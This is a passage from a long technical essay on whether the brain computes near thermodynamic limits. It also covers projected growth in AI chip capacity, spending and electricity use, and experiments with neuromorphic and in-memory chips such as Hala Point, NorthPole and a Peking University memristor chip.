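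Another participant, spxtr, tested Cannell's wiring figure on a real 100-meter coaxial cable. Given a one-watt signal, the cable loses 0.906 watts as heat and can carry at most about 160 billion bits per second. It therefore loses about 0.06 femtojoules (10^-15 joules) per bit per millimeter, while Cannell's figure for reliable wires on chips was on the order of 10 or more. Cannell replied that he had not proposed a minimum for every kind of cable, and that coaxial equipment in use takes 1 to 5 femtojoules. Even those numbers are below 10, which is hard to reconcile with a minimum energy for every nanometer of metal.

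Oldenziel divided the prize among DaemonicSigil, spxtr, Byrnes and Ege Erdil. He initially supported Cannell's view, but in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) he calls the tile model "likely invalid". He judged the entries as a layman and rewarded new technical arguments, so the award does not settle the physics. Still, the critics have the better case on the narrow question of thermodynamics, and Cannell conceded that he should have written "limits for conventional computation".

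With that qualification, the two sides are largely comparing the brain with different limits. By Carlsmith's central estimate, the brain achieves 5 × 10^13 FLOP/J. The central estimate of the CMOS limit at 8 bits is 24 times higher, which is not far from Cannell's position. The Landauer limit with ten erasures per FLOP is 600,000 times higher, close to Yudkowsky's six orders of magnitude. The remaining dispute is over the engineering question of whether anyone will build machines that get past the CMOS limit.

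### The disputed description of the brain

Physics can't show how much computation a synapse does. To one participant in the prize thread, it seemed impossible that synapses were anywhere near the efficiency limit, because sending a single spike across one takes about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules and thousands of ions that the cell must pump back afterward. Cannell replied that a synapse does much more than pass on one bit, since it also stores a weight, multiplies by it, amplifies the result and adjusts the weight as the brain learns. He thinks the learning needs about 8 bits of precision. The objector still doubted that this required so many molecules.

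Cannell's own work gives the objection some support. He cites measurements suggesting that synapses in one brain region have about 5 bits of precision, which by his formula would take only about 1,000 particles. His figure of 8 bits comes partly from artificial networks, and the brain may not learn the way they do.

Measurements of energy use don't settle whether the brain is close to the limits either. According to *Information thermodynamics* (2024), sending one bit through a chemical synapse takes about 10^5 kT, or 4 × 10^-16 joules. This is about 140,000 times the Landauer limit for erasing one bit, but less than half of what Cannell allows for an 8-bit multiplication. The synapse therefore looks far more efficient if its job is to multiply than if its job is to pass on one bit. Some neural signals use much more energy. *Brain activity and cognition*, a 2015 review, cites work on blowflies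 in which visual information took about 5 × 10^-14 joules per bit, some 17 million times the Landauer limit.

David Wolpert, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute who studies the thermodynamics of computation, expects neurons to be far from the Landauer limit, though he said he didn't know. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), notes on a discussion with Carlsmith, he observes that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its axon, the fiber that carries its output. He had found that ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins, come within about two orders of magnitude of the limit, and he expected neurons to do much worse.

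Wolpert also thinks the brain's heavy energy use is a reason to presume that evolution made it thermodynamically efficient. The two views are compatible, since evolution could have found the best design available to living cells, and that design could still be far from what physics allows. He adds that scientists understand too little about how the brain computes even to state the problem precisely.

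### The claim that the brain is at 1.26 times the limit

In *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, Ma and Guo (2026) estimate that the brain spends about 3 watts on computing and communication, and that the Landauer limit for this work is 2.37 watts. The brain would then use only 1.26 times the minimum power.

The 3 watts come from earlier research on the brain's energy use, but the 2.37 watts come from a model. An earlier version of the study, *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, gives the calculation. It multiplies three numbers:

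- the Landauer energy at body temperature, 2.97 × 10^-21 joules per bit
- the brain's assumed computing rate, 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s
- 128 erased bits per operation, for two 64-bit numbers

Ma and Guo derived the brain's computing rate from an estimate of how much it can store, 7.48 × 10^18 bytes, not from a count of erasures in a brain. They assumed that the brain works through this entire store every 50 milliseconds, and that each operation uses three 64-bit numbers, two inputs and one output.

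The storage estimate is itself theoretical. Ma and Guo simulated small groups of neurons and found that different starting conditions led to different repeating patterns of activity. They treated each possible pattern as a stored item, so the capacity depends on how finely the brain can distinguish moments in time. They used a resolution of the Planck time, 5.4 × 10^-44 seconds, although a spike lasts about a millisecond. Information grows only with the logarithm of the number of distinguishable moments, which limits the effect of this choice. By the study's formula, the timing of one signal holds 138 bits at the Planck time and 34 bits at a picosecond (10^-12 seconds). At a millisecond it would hold about 4 bits.

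The assumption about how neurons combine matters more. The figure of 7.48 × 10^18 bytes comes from modeling the brain as groups nested within groups, with each level multiplying the number of patterns. The same study gives a conservative estimate of 8.24 × 10^15 bytes, in which the small groups simply add up. Using that estimate in the same calculation lowers the minimum power to about 2.6 milliwatts, so the brain's 3 watts are about 1,100 times the minimum. If we instead use Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s and ten erasures per operation, the brain uses about 100,000 times the minimum.

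The result is also hard to reconcile with the energy that real synapses use. Ma and Guo's rate implies 8 × 10^20 erasures per second. At 10^5 kT per bit, 3 watts would be enough to send only about 7 × 10^15 bits per second through synapses, about 100,000 times fewer. Nearly all the erasures would have to happen outside the signals between neurons, and the study does not identify a mechanism for this.

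Ma and Guo call their limit "merely a rough reference", yet they treat the closeness of 3 watts to 2.37 watts as support for their model. This support is weak, because a model can be consistent with the laws of physics and still be wrong. Others have repeated the number with less caution. In *How does the brain do more with less energy?*, a commentary in the same journal, Wang (2026) accepts it and suggests that the brain may have almost reached its limit. Neuroscience News presents it as demonstrated in *How the Brain Achieves 79% Energy Efficiency*.

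### Efficient at what?

Even if every synapse worked at the limit, the brain might still do a particular job inefficiently. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* points out that FLOP/s measures how many pairs of numbers a machine can add or multiply in a second, which a user can observe. A count of synaptic operations can't be interpreted this way, because nobody knows how many of them a given task needs.

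Arithmetic is an extreme case in the chip's favor. Someone who takes a minute to multiply two four-digit numbers uses about 1,200 joules of brain energy. An H100 at peak speed uses about 10^-11 joules for a 64-bit multiplication, roughly 10^14 times less. Vision is a fairer test, because the brain did not evolve for arithmetic. An H100 at peak efficiency would need about 7 milliwatts to run Carlsmith's image classifier at a person's pace. The share of the brain that he guessed people use for the same task draws 2 to 20 milliwatts. By these rough numbers, the chip is already about as efficient as the brain at this task, even though it is 35 times less efficient by the general comparison. If fully human accuracy takes 100 times more computation, as Carlsmith allowed, the chip needs 0.7 watts and the brain is again much more efficient.

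Cannell argues that the brain's methods are efficient too, at least for the tasks it evolved to do. People recognize an image in about a tenth of a second, which leaves time for only a dozen or so steps from one group of neurons to the next. Artificial networks trained on images also learn to detect many of the same simple features as the early visual cortex. But two systems can arrive at the same solution even when a better one exists. Some good algorithms may need many sequential steps. A thousand steps at 10 milliseconds each would take a brain ten seconds, far too long to recognize a predator, while a chip could finish them almost at once. Evolution could not have used such a method, even if the method needed much less energy overall.

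### Matching the brain per joule would not cap total capacity

A limit on efficiency does not limit total computing capacity, because a data center can use far more power than a brain. If chips only matched the brain's efficiency, a one-gigawatt site would have the computing capacity of 50 million brains at 20 watts each, or 5 × 10^22 FLOP/s at 10^15 FLOP/s per brain. With H100s, the same power would provide the capacity of about 1.4 million brains, not counting the power needed for cooling and other equipment.

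Machines may not need to match the brain's efficiency to be worth running. Byrnes argued in the prize thread that an AI system with human abilities could use 1,000 times the brain's power, or 20 kilowatts, and its electricity would still cost less than a minimum-wage worker. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is about $2 an hour. Cannell largely agreed, but noted that efficiency matters a great deal for robots, which carry their own power supply. It would also matter if such systems became very common. By his figures, all the world's power, which he put at just under 5 terawatts, could run at most 250 million systems at 20 kilowatts each, compared with 250 billion at the brain's 20 watts.

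Cannell thought the supply of chips was, for the time being, a much tighter constraint than electricity. In 2023 he estimated that NVIDIA made a few hundred thousand high-end AI chips a year. Colossus 2 alone now has the capacity of several times that many chips.

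## Measured growth in AI chips and data centers

Chip companies have sold far more AI hardware since then. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5 times a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, as the first ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for NVIDIA's new H100. Other measures of AI hardware grow at different rates:

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period |
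|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity sold per quarter | 2.5 times | 9 months | since 2024 |
| Training compute of the largest language models | 5 times | 5.2 months | since 2020 |
| Computing capacity of the largest data center | 3.3 times | 7 months | since August 2024 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times | 1.7 years | since 2023 |
| Chip performance per watt | 1.3 to 1.4 times | 2 to 2.7 years | long-term trend |

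### Capacity sold and training compute

Most chip companies do not publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates sales from their revenue, estimated prices and assumptions about which models they sold. It then converts the chips into H100-equivalents. The results have wide margins of error. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA sold 422,000 H100s and H200s in the last quarter of 2023, with a 90 percent range of 356,000 to 501,000. The figures count all chips sold, including any still waiting for a building or a power supply.

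Epoch AI finds some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. NVIDIA has started shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had recorded no sales of it by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026. Meanwhile, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped twice as much computing capacity in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

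Training compute has grown faster than capacity sold. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown by a factor of 5 a year across the models that ranked among the five largest, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 4 to 6. Developers have multiplied their spending on training by about 3.5 each year, and each dollar has bought roughly 1.4 times as much computation as the year before, which together give a factor of about 5.

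A developer can increase training compute faster than the world's chip supply grows by using more of its chips for one model and training it for longer. This cannot go on indefinitely, because if training compute kept growing 5 times a year and total capacity only 2.5 times, the largest training run would use a share of the world's capacity 32 times as large after five years. The two rates also differ partly because they cover different periods, and the trend in training compute includes the surge of 2023.

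The capacity of the largest data center has also grown faster than the total. Epoch AI finds that the record capacity for a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was equivalent to about 80,000 H100s.

### Why price-performance moves in steps

Price-performance is the computing rate that a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation. Epoch AI measures it across 24 types of chip by dividing the total performance of all the chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them, so the best-selling chips count the most. Each chip's performance is its peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 gets about the same score at 8 bits as at 16, because it does twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long.

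By this measure, price-performance grew 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. But until mid-2024 it grew only 6 percent a year, because most of the money was spent on the same chip, the H100, at nearly the same price. Then NVIDIA introduced its Blackwell chips. Per dollar, the GB200 delivers 1.76 times the performance of an H100 at its 2025 price, and the GB300 delivers 2.33 times. Blackwell chips went from 20 percent of spending in the last quarter of 2024 to 79 percent a year later, and average price-performance roughly doubled.

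Because the data cover only one big change of generation, the growth rate depends on how it is calculated. The 49 percent comes from fitting a curve to all 12 quarters. Comparing the first quarter with the last gives about 40 percent a year. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, gives a doubling time of about 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or 32 percent a year.

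Raw counts of operations per dollar jump when a chip supports a shorter, less precise number format, even if nothing else about the chip has changed. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* avoids these jumps by comparing all chips at 32 bits, but it misses real gains for AI, which mostly uses shorter numbers. Common AI formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI thinks they can shrink little or no further.

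Price-performance also depends on profit margins. Google's TPU v6e scores 5.88 to the H100's 1, partly because Epoch AI uses what Google pays its suppliers, while NVIDIA's prices include NVIDIA's margin. If buyers switched to cheaper designs or NVIDIA cut its prices, average price-performance would rise without any technical progress. This is one reason trends may break as chip designs diversify.

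Much of the recent growth in the same data came from higher spending. Buyers spent about $39 billion on these chips in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, all in 2025 dollars. In 2024 spending tripled, while price-performance improved by 23 percent. In 2025 spending rose by only 63 percent, but price-performance improved by 91 percent. Better chips therefore made up for much of the slowdown in spending growth.

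### Energy efficiency and new transistors

Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, found that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips had doubled about every two years. Epoch AI's November 2026 update still gives 40 percent a year, but it also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which equals 29 percent a year. NVIDIA's chips fit the lower figure better. The B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100, released four years earlier, a gain of about 32 percent a year. Its gain over the H100, released two years earlier, is about 26 percent a year. The calculations below use 40 percent, so they are somewhat optimistic.

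The energy used for each AI task has fallen much faster, by a factor of ten or more per year according to the International Energy Agency's 2026 report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Much of this fall comes from better software, which reduces the computation a task needs but does not increase the number of operations a chip performs per joule. Chips' performance on a task can also improve faster than their arithmetic speed. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6. Its index for agents also accounts for memory and the links between chips.

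New generations of transistors will supply only part of the improvement in energy efficiency. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, announced in April 2025 that it would start making chips with a process called A14 in 2028. It promised that A14 would use up to 30 percent less power at the same speed as N2, a process due to enter production in late 2025, and fit over 20 percent more logic in the same area. Using 30 percent less power means doing 1.43 times as much work per joule, a gain of 13 percent a year over about three years. IBM's promised gain of up to 70 percent within five years would be about 11 percent a year.

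Even if manufacturers deliver all they promise, better transistors would therefore account for a third to a half of the recent trend in efficiency. The rest would have to come from better chip designs and lower precision, and the easy gains from precision are mostly gone.

AI chips still have some transistor improvements left to use. According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA's H100 and Blackwell chips use versions of the same TSMC process, 4N and 4NP. Little of the Blackwell B200's advantage over the H100 therefore comes from new transistors. AMD's MI350 and Google's TPU v7 already use a newer 3-nanometer process.

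### Five more years at the same rate

If the computing capacity sold each year kept growing 2.5-fold annually, it would be about 98 times as large after five years (2.5^5). If price-performance improved 1.49-fold a year, each dollar would buy about 7.3 times as much capacity by then, so annual spending on chips would have to rise about 13-fold, or 68 percent a year. That would take spending from $196 billion in 2025 to about $2.6 trillion in 2030.

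The required spending is sensitive to how fast price-performance improves. Spending would have to rise 8-fold at the fast end of Epoch AI's confidence interval and 21-fold at the slow end. At the longer-term rate of 32 percent a year, it would have to rise about 24-fold.

An increase of 68 percent a year is close to what happened in 2025, and the IEA expects the largest technology companies to increase their capital spending by 75 percent in 2026. But $2.6 trillion is more than six times their total capital spending in 2025, which was a little over $400 billion, and it covers only the chips. Servers, networks and buildings add substantially to the cost, as Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* notes.

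The electricity needed would grow even faster than spending. If energy efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, it rises 5.4-fold in five years, and the power drawn by each year's new chips rises about 18-fold. If efficiency improves by only 29 percent a year, that power rises 27-fold.

### Can the electricity projection and the chip trend both hold?

The IEA expects much slower growth. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency projected data centers would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, roughly double their present use. The projection comes from the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario, which starts from governments' existing and announced policies.

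That total includes data centers that do little AI work. According to Enlit World, the IEA's earlier 2026 projection was 950 terawatt-hours, of which AI-focused data centers would use 465. The 465 would be three times what they used in 2025, which implies they used about 155 terawatt-hours that year.

If computing capacity in use grew 2.5 times a year and efficiency 1.4 times, AI's electricity use would grow about 1.8 times a year. Starting from 155 terawatt-hours in 2025, it would pass the IEA's 2030 figure for AI before the end of 2027. By 2030 it would be about 2,800 terawatt-hours, nearly three times the IEA's projection for all data centers.

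This calculation assumes that the chips in use grow as fast as the chips sold. Starting from the chips' power draw gives a lower but still very large figure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that all the AI chips it tracks would draw over 10 gigawatts, before counting servers and cooling. An 18-fold increase would bring this to over 180 gigawatts. At full power all year, those chips would use about 1,600 terawatt-hours. Chips do not run at full power all the time, which would lower the total, but servers and cooling would raise it.

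Computing capacity can grow 98-fold through 2030 on three times the electricity only if chips become 33 times more efficient in five years, which means doubling their efficiency every year. That is six times the improvement the recent trend would bring, though still below the estimated ceiling for conventional CMOS chips.

The IEA's projection still allows for a lot of growth in computing. With three times the electricity and 5.4 times the efficiency, the computing capacity in use would grow about 16-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year.

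Both projections could be wrong. Extending Epoch AI's trend to 2030 assumes that no shortage slows growth, while the IEA assumes that growth slows sharply. The IEA reports that electricity use by AI-focused data centers grew 50 percent in 2025, but its projection that this use will triple by 2030 requires average growth of only 25 percent a year. The agency argues that shortages make faster growth less likely before 2030 and sees more potential for it afterward. If companies keep selling 2.5 times more capacity each year through 2027 and manage to connect it to power, the IEA's figure for 2030 will probably be too low.

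### Packaging, memory, power and capital

In 2025 the tightest limits on chip production were packaging and memory. An AI chip combines one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, with stacks of fast memory called high-bandwidth memory. TSMC joins them using CoWoS, an advanced packaging process. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's supply of CoWoS packaging and of high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 percent of the supply of advanced logic dies.

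Other buyers now get so little packaging and memory that these companies can get more only if manufacturers expand production. TSMC increased its CoWoS packaging capacity from about 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later. Capacity grew by a factor of about 2.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027.

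AI companies can still take advanced logic production from makers of phones and other products, but probably not for five years at the present rate of growth. Performance per chip has risen about 1.6 times a year since 2015. To sell 2.5 times as much capacity each year, companies would need about 1.56 times as many chips each year, or nine times as many after five years. Nine times AI's 12 percent share is more than the world's entire 2025 output of advanced logic, so manufacturers would have to build new factories or get much more performance from each piece of silicon.

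Electricity supply is another bottleneck. Many developers in the United States plan to burn gas on site because connecting to the grid takes so long. The IEA found that only about a fifth of these projects have started clearing land or building. To serve a data center reliably, a gas plant needs 30 to 70 percent more capacity than the site's demand, and orders for gas turbines rose 70 percent in 2025, straining supply. Transformers and power electronics may also run short as AI servers use more power in the same space. That amount rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA expects another fourfold increase by 2027.

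The AI projects already planned would need a great deal of power, though some may never open. According to Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), a Chinese report on the IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, fewer than 100 large projects would together need 50 gigawatts, about as much as the United Kingdom's peak demand.

Capital could run short too. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. To keep increasing that spending, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or raise money from investors. The IEA therefore expects growth to depend partly on how confident investors are that AI will pay off. Some AI companies are still increasing their spending quickly. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July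 and September 2026, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth of its compute spending at 4x a year, compared with 3x for OpenAI.

Past growth rates show how fast computing capacity has grown and how much of the growth came from higher spending or better chips, but not when a shortage will slow it. Packaging and memory were already scarce in 2025, yet sales of computing capacity kept rising quickly because manufacturers expanded production and Blackwell chips provided more capacity per dollar. A shortage of transformers or a loss of investor confidence might be harder to overcome, and sales figures would not predict either.

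Construction plans are more informative about the next year or two, because a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, about 2.5 times that of Colossus 2 in November 2026. If no other site overtakes it, the capacity of the largest data center will have doubled about every 11 months over that period, rather than every seven.

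## Experiments with brain-inspired and in-memory chips

When electricity is scarce, a company can do more computing if its chips waste less energy. Much of the waste in AI chips comes from moving numbers between the memory and the circuits that do arithmetic. The brain stores and computes in the same place, since a synapse both holds the strength of a connection and applies it. Some engineers have copied this arrangement with artificial neurons that exchange spikes, and others with ordinary arithmetic done inside or beside the memory. The resulting chips have beaten conventional ones at particular tasks, sometimes by large margins, but the margins depend heavily on the task and the chip used for comparison.

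### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

Longer wires lose more energy, and a number in external memory has to travel millimeters or centimeters to reach a multiplier whose parts are micrometers apart. Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, put the energy used by the logic for one multiplication and addition at 0.1 to 5 picojoules (pJ, or 10^-12 joules). Fetching and moving a single number can take hundreds of picojoules.

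This problem is severe for language models because they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and use nearly all their weights for each one. For a model with 3 billion 4-bit weights, fetching all the weights from external memory takes 0.06 joules per token at 5 pJ per bit. The arithmetic, about 6 billion FLOP, takes only 0.004 joules at an H100's peak efficiency.

Operators reduce the energy used to fetch weights by batching, which means serving many users at once. With 64 users, the chip fetches each weight once and uses it 64 times, so fetching uses about 0.001 joules per token, less than the arithmetic uses. But each user waits longer for the next token, and the chip still has to fetch a separate record of every conversation. A chip that keeps its weights beside the arithmetic circuits can be efficient without large batches.

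Communication takes a lot of energy in the brain too. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) cites figures from earlier research showing that the brain's gray matter uses 3 watts, with about 1.67 going to communication and 0.05 to computation. The brain keeps its power use low partly by sending few signals.

### How spiking and in-memory chips work

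A neuromorphic chip imitates this economy. Each of its cores stores a group of artificial neurons together with the weights of their connections, and it does most of its work only when a spike arrives:

1. When a neuron's running total passes a threshold, its core sends out a short message with the neuron's address and resets the total.
2. The chip's internal network carries the message to the cores whose neurons are connected to the sender.
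3. Each receiving core reads the relevant weights from its own memory and adds them to its neurons' totals. It does not need to multiply, because a simple spike is either present or absent.
4. The totals leak away over time unless more spikes arrive. Any total that passes the threshold starts the process again.

How much work a spiking chip saves depends on how many neurons stay silent. If 1,000 neurons each connect to the same 1,000 others, a conventional chip does a million multiplications to pass one set of signals between them. If only 1 percent of the neurons fire, a spiking chip does 10,000 additions. But if the network needs 100 rounds of spikes to reach an answer, the spiking chip does a million additions in total, and it also has to deliver all the spikes.

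In-memory computing can work without spikes. Its most literal form is a grid of wires with a small device at each crossing, whose conductance (how easily current passes through it) represents a weight. The chip applies the inputs as voltages along the rows. By Ohm's law, each device passes a current equal to its conductance times the voltage, and the currents add up where they meet in a column. The current leaving column i is therefore I_i = Σ_j G_ij V_j, where V_j is the voltage on row j and G_ij is the conductance at the crossing. A grid of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns does a million multiplications at once without moving any weights.

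The result is an analog current, so the chip needs converters to turn it back into digital numbers, and these take space and energy. The memory devices also vary, and their conductance drifts after they are programmed. Many designers therefore choose near-memory computing, which uses ordinary digital arithmetic but gives each core its own small memory.

### The largest spiking machines

Intel built Hala Point from 1,152 of its Loihi 2 chips, in a case the size of a microwave oven, and delivered it to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024. It has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses and draws at most 2,600 watts. Intel rates it at up to 20 quadrillion (2 × 10^16) operations per second and more than 15 trillion 8-bit operations per joule when running conventional neural networks. That efficiency would be about five times that of an H100 running without its shortcut for zeros.

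Intel's small print makes this comparison much less impressive. The test network processed random noise instead of performing a useful task. Engineers had removed nine in ten of its connections, and only 10 percent of its neurons were active. Intel states that Hala Point can process 380 trillion synapses per second, about one fiftieth of its headline rate. The headline rate therefore probably includes operations that a conventional chip would perform but Hala Point skips. Skipping them is a real saving if the network works equally well without them, but a test on random noise cannot show whether it does.

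Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories fitted the complete wiring of a fruit fly's brain, about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, onto 12 Loihi 2 chips, according to the lab's *Advancing neuromorphic computing at the Neural Exploration and Research Lab*. The simulation ran more than 100 times faster than one on conventional hardware, with the largest advantage when few neurons were active. Based on Hala Point's totals, 12 chips should hold about 12 million neurons and 1.3 billion synapses. The fly's brain used about 1 percent of that neuron capacity and 4 percent of the synapse capacity, because its irregular wiring ran into limits on how many connections the hardware can store for each neuron. A machine's nominal capacity can therefore greatly overstate the size of the brain it could simulate.

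The largest machine by number of neurons is Darwin Monkey, which Zhejiang University unveiled in August 2025. Zhejiang University's *World's first 2-billion-neuron brain-inspired computer unveiled by ZJU* (2025) describes 960 Darwin-III chips with more than 2 billion neurons in total, drawing about 2,000 watts in typical use. Live Science's *China's 'Darwin Monkey' is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer* reports that it has more than 100 billion synapses, which may be fewer than Hala Point has. The university has used it to simulate the brains of worms, zebrafish, mice and macaques at various scales. It can also solve mathematical problems and write text by running a brain-inspired version of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The university's announcement doesn't report the model's speed, accuracy or energy use.

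SpiNNaker2 is more flexible because it simulates neurons in software. Each chip runs that software on about 150 small Arm processors, of the type common in phones. Sandia's system, Braunfels, has 1,152 chips and can model 175 million neurons. The first projects on Braunfels were numerical simulations, such as following random walks to calculate how heat flows through an object. According to Blocks and Files (2025), the current maximum SpiNNaker2 system has more than 10.5 million cores, 60 times as many as Braunfels. With the same number of neurons per core, it could model about 10.5 billion neurons, an eighth of the number in a human brain.

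### The distance to a human brain

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 43 times as many as Darwin Monkey. It also has about 1,000 times as many synapses, even at the low estimate of 10^14. The table shows how much power each machine would need at human scale if power grew in proportion to size.

| | Neurons | Synapses | Power | Scaled by neurons | Scaled by synapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
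| Hala Point | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | up to 2,600 W | 194 kW | 2 MW |
| Darwin Monkey | 2 billion | 100 billion | about 2,000 W | 86 kW | 2 MW |
| Human brain | 86 billion | 10^14 | 20 W | | |

The synapse figure is the better guide because the machine has to store every connection. Intel says Hala Point can run all its neurons 20 times faster than a human brain, but the extra speed doesn't provide memory for the missing synapses. Two megawatts is 100,000 times the brain's power, and the estimate would rise to 20 megawatts if the brain has 10^15 synapses. Communication between chips could raise the total, and newer chips could lower it.

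Two megawatts is about a five-hundredth of the power of Colossus 2's computing equipment, so electricity doesn't prevent anyone from building such a machine. Brain-inspired chips also might not save much power. At the 8 bytes per connection that Sandberg and Bostrom assumed, 10^14 synapses would fit in the memory of 10,000 H100s. Those draw 7 megawatts, only 3.5 times as much as the brain-inspired machine, although the two might run at very different speeds.

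### NorthPole and a small language model

IBM's NorthPole is a near-memory chip with no spiking neurons. It has 256 cores, each with 0.75 megabytes of memory beside its arithmetic circuits, and it keeps all of a model's weights there. In *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole*, Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues (2024) tested it against four NVIDIA chips on the same 3-billion-parameter language model.

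Each of the model's 14 layers ran on its own NorthPole card, and two more cards shared the output stage. To produce a token, each card passes a small set of numbers to the next, and the weights stay where they are. The 16 cards served 28 users and produced 28,356 tokens per second while drawing 672 watts.

| | Users at once | Time per token (ms) | Tokens per joule | NorthPole's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
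| NorthPole | 28 | 0.99 | 42.2 | |
| H100 | 1 | 2.46 | 0.58 | 73 times |
| H100 | 16 | 4.78 | 4.78 | 9 times |
| L4 | 64 | 46.3 | 19.2 | 2.2 times |

IBM's headline 73-fold gain in energy efficiency compares NorthPole serving 28 users with an H100 serving one, the setting in which the H100 responds fastest but wastes the most energy. NorthPole is only 2.2 times more efficient than the L4, a small NVIDIA chip for running models, when the L4 serves 64 users, but the L4 then takes 47 times as long to produce each user's next token. NorthPole's clearest achievement is combining speed with efficiency, which matters for conversation and for AI agents that work through many steps in sequence.

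Appuswamy and colleagues could not measure the GPUs' power at each batch size, so they used one fixed figure for each GPU model, 700 watts for the H100. A GPU serving one user spends much of its time waiting for memory and probably draws less, so the 73-fold figure is probably too high. NorthPole also used 4-bit numbers for the signals between layers, while the GPUs used 16-bit numbers because the team knew of no suitable 4-bit software for them. Appuswamy and colleagues attribute most of the advantage to memory bandwidth rather than precision. That is plausible with one user, but with 64 users arithmetic matters more, and using shorter numbers on the GPUs might shrink the 2.2-fold gap. Lower precision reduced accuracy only slightly. On a set of programming problems, the model solved 29.2 percent within ten tries on NorthPole and 30.0 percent on a GPU.

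The GPUs had a manufacturing advantage, since IBM made NorthPole on a 12-nanometer process, several generations behind the H100's. In earlier image-recognition tests, according to NAND Research (2023), NorthPole was 25 times more energy-efficient than NVIDIA's V100 but only five times more efficient than the H100. The Next Platform points out that the V100 is similar to NorthPole in process, size and number of transistors, so the 25-fold figure is the better measure of the design. The fivefold figure is more useful to someone deciding which chip to buy.

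NorthPole's main weakness is its small memory. DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, combined 288 cards in a rack that draws 30 kilowatts. The rack's cores have about 55 gigabytes of memory in total, less than the 80 gigabytes on a single H100. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has 120 billion parameters, would need 440 cards in two racks. At 4 bits each, its weights take up about 60 gigabytes and would fit on one H100, though one H100 would serve users far more slowly.

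Larger models also use the cards less efficiently. The rack can run 18 copies of the 3-billion-parameter model, which works out to about 17 tokens per joule if it draws its full 30 kilowatts. With three copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, each serving 28 users, it produces about one token per joule. One reason is that each copy of the larger model passes its work through about 80 stages in sequence. With 28 users, at most 28 of those stages can be busy at once, and the cores' memory has no room for many more conversations.

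### The Peking University chip

In July 2026 a team led by Yang Yuchao of Peking University announced a chip with a much larger speedup on a much narrower task, reconstructing the folded surface of a patient's brain as a three-dimensional model for uses such as guiding surgeons. Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world's first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026) compares the chip's speed to the brain's because brain signals operate over milliseconds, but the chip does not perform the brain's functions.

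The method treats the surface as changing shape over time. A trained neural network determines how each point should move, and a solver advances the surface in small steps. If a step's error exceeds a set tolerance, the solver tries a smaller step. In *A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (2026), Cai, Tao and colleagues store the network's weights in memristors, devices whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them. Heat switches their material between crystalline and glassy states, with many usable levels in between.

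Memristor conductance drifts after writing, which normally corrupts the weights. Cai and colleagues controlled the drift and used it to set the size of each step, so the solver no longer has to search for a step size. One iteration takes 2.12 milliseconds. For the whole reconstruction, the design was 50 to 478 times faster than NVIDIA's A100. It was also 4 to 36 times faster than earlier chips built for this kind of calculation and used 12 to 25 times less power.

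The A100 dates from 2020, and the H100's peak speed at 16 bits is about three times higher. If this task sped up in proportion, the advantage over an H100 would be about 16 to 150 times, but the task might speed up less because the solver takes many short steps. The A100 comparison measures time, not energy, and combines hardware measurements with simulations rather than timing two complete machines.

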